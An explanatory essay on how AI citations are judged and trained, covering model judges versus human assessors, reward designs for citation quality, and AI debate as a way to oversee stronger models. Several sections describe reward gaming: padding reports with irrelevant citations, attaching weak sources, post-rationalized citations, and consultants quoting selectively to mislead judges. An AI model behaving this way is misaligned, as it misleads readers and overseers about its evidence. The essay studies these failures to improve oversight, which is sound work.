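The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the institute's trained assessors with GPT-4o. Both labeled 6,742 examples, each pairing a sentence with a passage it cited, as full, partial or no support. They chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 1,211 pairs, while the assessors found none in 2,338.

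Assessors' mistakes caused some of the disagreement. Another person who re-examined a sample of the disputed pairs agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o had sometimes labeled a passage as partial support when it only shared a theme with the sentence. A second model, Llama 3.1, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, so agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that both are right.

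*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. The model ranked the competing systems much as people did but gave almost all of them higher scores. With half credit for partial support, one system's precision was 41% by the assessors' judgments and 68% by the model's. A developer can therefore use such a judge to compare two systems, but an overseer shouldn't take its percentages literally.

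Other studies from 2026 report closer agreement. Zhang and colleagues had two people and a model judge compare 70 medical claims with the quotations offered as support, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair of raters. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 between a model judge and a legal expert, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 across five ways of classifying citations. The model judges may have improved, but some of the tasks were also easier. Comparing a claim with a short quotation takes less care than comparing it with a long passage. *GANDR* tested its legal checker only on the 131 claims that two annotators had labeled the same way, which leaves out the most debatable cases.

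High agreement can also hide a serious weakness. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether references exist. It matched a person's labels on 96% of 50 citations, but a judge that calls every reference real could have produced the same result. When tested on 73 references that a person had identified as fabricated, the judge caught 78%.

Verma's experiment measured the same weakness in judging support. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that led to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Telling the models to check the specific page helped, but also made them reject more good citations. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught 66.3% of wrong pages, up from 48.5%, but its false alarm rate rose from 15.6% to 22.6%. The real gap may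 be slightly smaller, because some altered citations still supported the text by chance.

A source can also mislead a judge. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, showed models false claims with fabricated evidence, and the models' belief in the claims rose by 93% on average. The study measured belief in the claims, not judgments of whether the evidence supported them, but references that look authoritative could also sway a judge toward accepting a claim. A judge assessing support should therefore see the claim and the passage without the author's or journal's name, unless the claim is about them. A separate check is needed for whether the source is genuine and reliable.

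### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of supported citations that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported citations that it rejects. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and that 700 of 1,000 citations really do support their claims:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
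|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unsupported | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The judge marks 72% of citations as supported. This is close to the true 70%, but only because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Of the 720 citations it passes, 90 are unsupported (one in eight), and of the 280 it rejects, 70 are supported (one in four).

The errors don't cancel out in better or worse reports. If only 40% of citations were supported, the same judge would pass 54%, and a third of those passes would be wrong. If 90% were supported, it would pass 84%. The judge therefore scores bad reports too high and good ones too low, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

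Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate. The reported rate consists of correct passes and wrong ones:

> reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

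The correction fails if the error rates were measured on easier citations than the ones being checked. Verma's results show that a judge's specificity can be 99% for citations to unrelated cases but far lower for wrong page numbers. Using 99% instead of 70% in the example would give a true rate of about 80%. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge does little better than guessing. On court opinions, GPT-4o-mini passed 56% of valid citations and rejected 60% of those with wrong page numbers. For that judge, a five-point error in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by more than 30 points.

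A safer method is to have people label separate random samples of the passes and rejections from the same set of reports. Suppose the checker passes 72% of citations, and people find that 87.5% of the sampled passes and 25% of the sampled rejections are supported. The estimated true rate is then 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70, with no need for error rates from another test. With 100 passes and 100 rejections, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

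### Which verdicts should go to a person

The correction estimates how many passes are wrong but can't identify which ones. If a conclusion depends on eight decisive citations, and one pass in eight is wrong, the chance that all eight are sound is only about 34%, assuming the errors are independent. A person should therefore read every decisive citation, including those the judge passed. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing research reports that similarly verifies only the claims that could affect its judgment, and records what it could not resolve.

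Rejections are the next verdicts to check, because a writer who trusts them all may delete good evidence. *GANDR*'s checker found 87.5% of the legal claims that needed attention, and 80% of the claims it flagged did need it, so a reviewer would have cleared about one flagged claim in five. Verdicts of partial support are also worth checking, since people and models disagree most about these.

Some cases should go to a person whatever the judge decides. If a page blocked the checker, a person with a subscription may be able to open it. If the program can't find the judge's quotation in the source, either the judge invented it or the software garbled the text, and a person can check which. *GANDR* lists claims of absence, such as "no court has ruled on this", as a known difficulty, because there may be no passage that states them.

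The person should read the claim and the passage before seeing the judge's verdict. In a second part of the TREC 2024 comparison, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when they hadn't seen it. The two parts used different topics, but some of the increase probably came from assessors following the model. An overseer who follows the judge in the same way will miss the errors that the review is supposed to catch.

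## Training models to cite only what supports the claim

A citation checker can also help train the model that writes the reports. Developers first trained models to imitate well-cited answers, then trained them on people's preferences between answers, and now often use an automated checker's score as the reward.

### Imitation and human preference

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text-based web browser. They first had people use the browser, then trained the model to imitate them from about 6,000 records of the searches they ran, the links they opened and the extracts they quoted. Each quoted extract became a reference for the final answer. A model trained only this way is unlikely to do much better than the people it copies.

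The researchers therefore also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people saw two answers with their references and chose the better one. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. In one method, the main model wrote 64 answers to a question and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted score. People preferred these answers to the imitation-only model's 68% of the time. The other method, reinforcement learning, adjusted the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, which people preferred to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. People also preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' in 56% of comparisons.

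People were choosing between whole answers, so these figures don't show how much the citations improved. If raters judge accuracy from the references the model selected, the method also lets the model get a good rating by choosing convincing references and leaving out contrary ones. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

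GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had to back each answer with an exact quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, allowed the model to produce only text from the source while it was quoting, so it couldn't invent a quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The model first imitated examples that had passed both tests. A reward model then learned from 33,242 rated pairs of answers. These are the shares of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

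| Training and selection | Short factual questions | Questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain, but picking the best of many answers clearly helped. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the best answer had a low predicted score. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, its success rate rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on the others.

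Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false. For example, a quotation from a novel can fully support an answer that is true only in the novel. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, GopherCite was no more truthful than before. The reward model also received only the quotation, so it could not detect whether the next sentence in the document retracted the point.

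### Rewards from a citation checker

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers now often use a model judge to calculate the reward. Usually, the model being trained writes several reports on the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the reports that scored above the group's average.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a model with eight billion parameters in this way. Half of the reward depends on a rubric, which is a list of things that a good report on the question should contain. Citations make up 20%, and the rest is for correct formatting and enough searches. The citation part, which adapts a design from *DR Tulu* (2025), works as follows:

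1. A program splits the report into cited and uncited claims.
2. For a cited claim, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives a recall score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't.
3. The judge gives a precision score of 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. Uncited claims get 1.
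4. The two scores are combined into one, called F1, and averaged over all claims:

> F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

The average F1 counts for 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on whether the citations refer to documents the agent retrieved, whether they are attached to more than a word or two, how evenly they are spread through the text, and whether there are at least six different ones.

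The judge's instructions are lenient. The judge can choose "fully supported" if the snippets support "most information" in the claim. It should call a snippet relevant if it supports "some key points", and irrelevant if the claim is "almost unrelated" to it. The instructions don't specify how to label a snippet that is on topic but supports nothing in the claim.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR.CREDIT*, use a stricter test. The judge splits the exact claim into its factual parts, keeping names, numbers, dates, comparisons, causes and qualifiers. It gives full marks only if the sources directly support every part; a shared topic or a plausible inference doesn't count. The judge tests all of a claim's sources together, then each one on its own. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the joint result and the share of sources that pass on their own, as in F1, so sources that add nothing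 lower the score.

The description of Dr.Credit's reward leaves open whether a source that supports only part of a claim counts as passing on its own. Some claims need two such sources. For example, a claim about George Harrison's age when an album came out needs both his date of birth and the release date. If partial support counts, the claim gets full marks. If it doesn't, the share of passing sources is zero and so is the score, which would teach the model not to combine sources. Any developer who copies this design should count a source that supplies a necessary part of the evidence.

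*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a reward that is easier to compute because it doesn't require judging whether a source supports the claim. The model reads a passage from a published paper with the citation removed, searches for candidates and chooses one. It earns a reward only if it picks the paper that the author cited. This is a practical way to teach a model to search, but it relies on the author having cited well. A model trained this way on the opioid literature would be rewarded for repeating the misuse of Porter and Jick's letter.

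### What the training improved

DeepRubric's developers measured citation precision and recall on a benchmark of scientific questions, AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2:

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitating 200 examples from GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 72.1% |
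| After 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

Imitating 200 good examples produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then raised precision by about eight points and recall by about eleven. The developers trained on the whole reward at once, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the citation part.

Dr.Credit's average score on four benchmarks rose from 37.6 for the original model to 52.4 after imitation, 58.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.7 with the full method. The last gain of 3.5 points came from crediting the model for individual searches and page visits that turned up useful evidence, not from the strict citation test, which both reinforcement learning runs used. None of the four benchmarks has a separate score for citations, so it is unknown whether the stricter test produced better citations than DeepRubric's.

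High citation scores also don't guarantee sound conclusions. The DR Tulu model, trained with a similar citation reward, reached 88.6% precision in the DeepRubric comparison. But Singha Roy and colleagues, whose tests included the same benchmark, judged most of the model's main conclusions materially misleading. A reward that checks one claim at a time doesn't teach a model how strongly to state a conclusion drawn from many sources.

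### What a model earns by padding

Suppose a report on opioids makes four factual claims and gives each a single citation that fully supports it. A second version adds to each claim two more citations that are about opioids but don't support it, so only four of its 12 citations are useful. A precision test that counts any on-topic citation as correct gives both versions 100%. A stricter test that counts only supporting citations gives the first version 100% and the second 4/12, or 33%.

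The table adds two other ways to write the report and shows what the two reward formulas would give for support:

| Version of the report | On-topic precision | Strict precision | DeepRubric's average F1 | Dr.Credit's support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims, four supporting citations | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus eight on-topic citations | 100% | 33% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four claims, only one of them cited | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1 |
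| Four trivial claims, each with a supporting citation | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

DeepRubric's F1 doesn't fall in the second row, even if its judge is perfectly accurate, because the judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, and one good snippet is enough to make the whole group count as supportive and relevant. The padded version also gains slightly from the bonus for using six different citations. If nothing else changes, its total reward is about 0.005 higher than the clean version's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under Dr.Credit's formula, the padded version loses 0.045. Both amounts are small, but training compares reports on the same question, so even a small advantage can shape a model's behavior when the reports are otherwise equally good. These figures are calculated from the published formulas, not measured in trained models.

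Dr.Credit's test still can't detect duplicate citations, because each would pass when tested alone. A reward prompt in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with this by having the judge look for citations that repeat what another provides, as well as irrelevant ones. It also has the judge count how many of the necessary facts the citations cover, which requires someone to list those facts in advance.

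Dr.Credit applies a similar idea while the agent is still searching. It keeps a record of the evidence found for each rubric item, and a newly opened page earns credit only for what it adds. Without this record, the average score on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points. A developer could reward the citations in the finished report in the same way, giving full credit to the first source for a fact and none to a source that copies it. An independent study that confirms the fact should still earn credit.

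### When a model cites too little or says too little

A model that learns only to avoid bad citations can do so by citing very little. In the third row of the table, three factual claims have no source, yet precision is perfect. DeepRubric's recall score penalizes this because each uncited claim that needs a source scores zero. Dr.Credit's citation score seems to cover only claims that have a citation. Dr.Credit does instruct the agent to cite every significant factual claim, but this is weaker than penalizing the agent for leaving claims uncited.

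Models can also cite the wrong parts of a sentence. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), someone asks how long the character Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The response cites two documents for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months". Many such citations can raise the average while the actual answer has no source. DeepRubric's requirement that citations cover more than a word or two discourages this.

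In the fourth version, every claim is true and supported but useless, such as "opioids are drugs". The rubric has to catch this because precision and recall can't. It makes up half of DeepRubric's reward and 70% of Dr.Credit's, so a report full of trivial claims would lose far more than it gained from perfect citations.

A recall penalty also encourages weak citations. Under DeepRubric's formula, an uncited claim that needs a source scores 0, while one with a partly supporting source scores 0.67. A model that can't find a good source therefore scores higher by attaching a weak one than by leaving the claim uncited. The model should have a better option, such as writing "no source found" for some credit. That credit should be lower than for a supported claim, or the model would stop looking for sources.

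### Whether the model used the source

A source can fully support a claim even if it had no influence on the model's answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may write "Berlin" from memory and then search the documents for one that mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document supports the claim and helped lead the model to make it. Attaching a source to an answer the model already had is called post-rationalization, and the reader sees the same citation in both cases.

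To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command-R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered questions from a standard set, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually about four tokens long, and added it to the end of a document that didn't support the claim. For example, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. They added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage as one of its sources.

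They ran this test with three kinds of document and counted only cases in which the model repeated its original statement:

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unrelated | 936 | 12% |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 57% |
| Already cited, but for a different statement | 525 | 55% |

The model seems to have chosen some citations by matching words. To check that the altered documents didn't contain the answer, the researchers gave the model one of them alone. The model reproduced the original statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with at least 30% when it had documents it had originally cited. The altered documents were therefore worse evidence, but by less than the researchers expected.

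The 57% is the share of relevant documents that the model cited after someone had planted a phrase in them, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A relevant document might also come close to supporting the claim once it contains the answer, so the 12% for random documents is clearer evidence of word matching. The experiment covered one older model, and a strict citation checker would reject the Nixon passage anyway. The experiment can't show how often a citation that does support its claim is unfaithful.

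Many readers don't need to know whether a model relied on a study or found it after writing the answer. A doctor who opens the study and finds that it supports the claim has good evidence either way. The difference matters when a reader treats the citation as an account of how the model reached its answer. If a journal retracts the study, a model that relied on it should change its conclusion, but a model that wrote from memory may find another study to cite. A model that already has an answer may also search only for studies that agree, so readers can learn little from its citations about the balance of the evidence. This risk is greater for a claim like "addiction is rare", which may appear hundreds of times in the model's training data.

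An overseer can test a decisive citation by changing the important fact in the source and running the agent again. A faithful agent should change its answer, or keep the answer and rely on other evidence. If it gives the same answer and still cites the altered passage, it wasn't using that passage. Wallat and colleagues also suggest that models label claims from memory as "model memory" instead of finding a source for them. A reward that gives such claims zero for lacking a citation teaches models to find a source anyway.

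### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can choose its citations as it writes, or finish a draft and then look for sources. The second approach is unfaithful by design, since the source arrives too late to influence the text, but it may still find better support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two, mostly with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage is the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer, and correctness combines citation precision and recall:

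| Dataset | Citing while writing: coverage, correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37%, 21% | 75%, 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65%, 12% | 78%, 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97%, 27% | 99%, 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27%, 94% | 74%, 75% |

Two librarians also examined samples from every method and found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers with later citations and 69% of the others. Citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 37% and 41%, respectively.

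Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes work, and citing while writing when precision matters most. But the most advanced method for citing afterwards also verified its citations, which might explain much of its advantage. The FEVER figures are also puzzling. The study defines recall and coverage almost identically, which would make 94% correctness impossible with 27% coverage. The correctness score may leave out claims without a citation. The clearest result is that both approaches need a good search. On FEVER, adding one raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

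A sensible compromise is for the model to write with the documents open and cite them as it goes, then make a second pass to remove citations that don't support their claims and look for missing ones. The report should mark the citations added in the second pass, so that an overseer knows which sources could have shaped the text.

Before training a model to cite better, a developer should check whether the citations are the problem. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on March 28, 2004. If the model answers "1960", the answer itself is wrong, and no choice of citations can support it. The citations are the problem when the model gives the right date but doesn't cite the document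 about the capital.

To separate the two, they tested 18 models on questions with known answers and sources, then scored the citations again using only the correct answers. They limited how many citations counted, so a model couldn't succeed by citing everything. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited the right one nearly every time. When a question required several, even GPT-5.2 found only 87% of the necessary documents for the questions it answered correctly, and 80% across all questions. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the figures were 76% and 63%. Models tended to cite too few documents, and had more trouble finding those that supply a step in the reasoning but don't contain the answer.

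A reward that doesn't distinguish wrong answers from bad citations can train a model to find citations for wrong answers. If a model incorrectly answers "1960" and is penalized only for its citations, it may learn to find a document that mentions 1960. Where the correct answer is known, the developer should penalize a wrong answer for being wrong and use the citation reward only to compare correct answers.

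## Contesting citations in AI debate

A training reward can penalize only the bad citations that its judge detects. Debate adds an opponent that gains by pointing out bad citations. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person who may know much less than the systems decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

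Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to explain how such a judge could settle a hard question. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge can only add and test whether one number at a time is prime. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks out that half to be split again. After about 30 halvings, the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A dispute over a long report could similarly narrow to one passage in one source.

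The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think must be tested by experiment in each setting. They also set a condition that applies directly to citations. Debaters may show the judge small parts of something too long to read, such as a web page, but debate works only if they can't fake those parts. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever sees the coin.

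### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with "consultancy" to measure what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions and then chooses. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

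Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The debaters and consultants, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could read the stories. In each turn, a debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is too close to tell apart. GPT-4 used the story badly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

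A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. These are the shares of right answers:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
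| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but they note that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When only the debaters could see the article, debate helped, but less than letting the judge read it. An overseer with time to read a decisive source should therefore do so rather than rely on what the debaters say about it.

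### What a confirmed quotation leaves open

The software in Khan and colleagues' experiment removed punctuation and capitalization from the quotation and the story, then searched for the quotation in the story. A match shows that the words occur in the story in that order. But "he is dead" would also match if a character had asked "He is dead?", and "the captain lied" would match if the full sentence was "Nobody believed that the captain lied". A quotation can also be complete and accurate but irrelevant to the question.

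GAVEL, a fact-checking system that tests quotations in a similar way, has the same limit. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note that the test establishes that a quotation is present, not that it means what the debater claims.

In a debate, the opponent has to supply the evidence a debater leaves out, and often doesn't. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 67% of the wrongly decided debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% that debater had not responded adequately to the other side. In 74% of the wrongly decided consultancies, where there is no opponent, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant who was quoting selectively for the wrong answer. The quotations were real, and the judge had no way to tell whether the consultant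 was leaving something out.

Genuine quotations still helped. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when debaters offered only quotations, less accurately when they added arguments, and least accurately with arguments alone. But these quotations came from stories, and a story is the final authority on its own plot. A confirmed quotation from a manufacturer's leaflet proves much less about a drug's safety, because the leaflet isn't the final authority on that. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to debates that quote published research.

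### Three recent experiments

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), debaters cited outside sources. The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds. Half of the 68 people recruited as judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference, with accuracy of 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. For skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

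Part of the ten-point gap may come from how the researchers chose judges. All 68 judges first judged consultancies. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges may have been more careful and more practiced.

The study's handling of sources also limits what we can conclude about citations. For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected web pages, deliberately including misinformation, and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets so that debaters had enough to cite. The judges could not open the pages. In one set of instructions, model judges were told to count a point as verified if the debater attached a web address to it, and the researchers describe no program that compared the point with the page.

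In one of their consultancies, the consultant had to argue against a true claim, that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. It cited a study suggesting that air conditioning might have helped droplets spread in a restaurant in Guangzhou, then blamed the direction of the airflow instead of the air conditioning itself. Even if the airflow was responsible, the study was some evidence for the claim. The judge began with 75% confidence that the claim was true and ended with 100% confidence that it was false.

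*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each human judge saw a single debate or consultancy, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

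Debate mostly did not make weaker AI models more accurate. Among models that the researchers had not primed with a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models usually started with the right answer, so they had less room than the people did to improve and more room to get worse. The debaters had no documents to cite and relied on prior knowledge.

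The third experiment, from May 2026, concerns debate as a source of training rewards. If no program can mark a model's answer, the developer may have to rely on a weaker model's verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic makes that verdict more accurate, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a second copy of that model acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

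The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 on three of five pairs of models and made no difference on the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. On the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The experiment didn't involve citations, but a judge of citations could easily make the same mistake by accepting a critic's objection that "that study covers only hospital patients" without looking at the study.

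| Experiment | Basis of the arguments | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Quotations from one hidden story | That the words were genuine |
| Rahman and colleagues | Web sources, some of them misinformation | Nothing beyond what the debaters wrote |
| Carro and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | Nothing beyond the judge's own knowledge |
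| Elasky and colleagues | A program or a puzzle solution | The answer itself |

### A procedure for objections

In court, a lawyer who thinks that evidence is improper objects and gives a ground, and the judge rules before the jury weighs the evidence. O'Keefe's proposal to screen arguments in AI debates needs someone to find the bad ones, and the opponent is well placed to do it. The procedure could run as follows:

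1. A debater who cites a source states the claim and gives the exact passage. Software confirms the wording.
2. The opponent may object once to each citation. The objection names a ground and points to something that the judge can look at.
3. The debater replies once, by defending the citation, narrowing the claim or withdrawing the source.
4. The judge rules on that citation alone and gives a reason in one sentence. The source stays, stays for a narrower claim, or goes.
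5. At the end, the judge weighs only what remains.

Five grounds for objection cover most of the problems a citation can have. Each is a critical question restated as an objection, so the objector has to support it.

| Ground | What the objector must show | Usual ruling if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the source | The cited passage, which lacks the stated fact | Remove the source |
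| Different population | The words that say whom the researchers studied | Keep the source for a narrower claim |
| Incomplete quotation | The missing words | Restore them, then reconsider the citation |
| Unsuitable authority | The author's lack of data, expertise or independence | Lower the weight, or remove the source if nothing backs the opinion |
| Duplicate | The trial, dataset or report that both sources use | Count the evidence once |

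A debater can support most of these objections with a quotation, which the same software can confirm. But a debater can't quote what a source leaves out, such as any follow-up after patients left hospital. In that case the objector should say what is missing, and the debater who cited the source should have to quote it.

The judge should rule on a citation without seeing the rest of the debate, because a judge who already favors one side may rule for it. Having someone else decide the debate also helps, because Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unconfirmed quotations even when instructed not to. If a model decides the debate, it can be a fresh copy that sees the debate with the rejected citation deleted. A person can't forget a citation at will, so if a person decides the debate, a second person or a model would have to rule on the citations.

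### An exchange about Porter and Jick's letter

Suppose two AI systems debate whether addiction is rare in outpatients who take opioids for years. Debater A argues that it is and quotes Porter and Jick: "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients". The software confirms that these words appear in the source.

Debater B objects that the quotation is incomplete and quotes the words that come next, "with no history of addiction". B also objects that the letter describes a different population, pointing to its statement that the patients were in hospital. A accepts the first objection but replies to the second that hospital patients received the same kinds of drugs, and that if these drugs were very addictive, a search of nearly 12,000 files would have found more than four cases.

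This is a reasonable reply, and the judge can't dismiss it only because the word "outpatients" is missing from the letter. The issue is whether treatment in hospital was similar enough to years of treatment. The judge therefore asks A to quote anything in the letter about how long the patients took the drugs or what happened to them afterwards, but there is nothing to quote. The judge restores the missing words and rules that A may use the letter for a claim about hospital patients with no history of addiction, but not for the claim about outpatients.

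With the invented likelihood ratios used earlier, a judge who started at 50% and rose to about 90% by imagining years of follow-up at home could drop to about 51% after the ruling.

A then cites a review article that also reports four addictions in 11,882 patients. B objects that the review duplicates the letter, quoting the passage that cites it, and the judge removes the review. Finally, A cites a five-year study of outpatients, invented for this example, that found little addiction. B objects that an opioid manufacturer paid for it. A replies that the researchers published their methods and data, which B has not faulted. The judge overrules B, though B may still argue that the funding is a reason for caution. A has lost two of its three sources but may still win, because the third is the only one that bears much on the question.

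### Delay, trivial objections and judges who cannot rule

If each side in a three-round debate cites ten sources and the other contests them all, the procedure adds 20 objections, 20 replies and 20 rulings to the six speeches. At three minutes per ruling, a human judge would spend an extra hour. With a limit of three objections per side, the rulings would take 18 minutes, and debaters would have to save their objections for the citations that matter most. Successful objections could be excluded from the limit, as successful challenges to line calls are in tennis.

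One reply to each objection is probably enough. Elasky and colleagues found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 decide together whether evidence supported a claim, and most of what they wrote in the second round was similar to the first. The panel used six model calls per decision, and its accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher to 4.4 points lower than a single call to GPT-5 mini across six datasets. Because the panel and the single call used different models, these figures don't isolate the effect of discussion, but they give little reason to extend arguments about the same passage.

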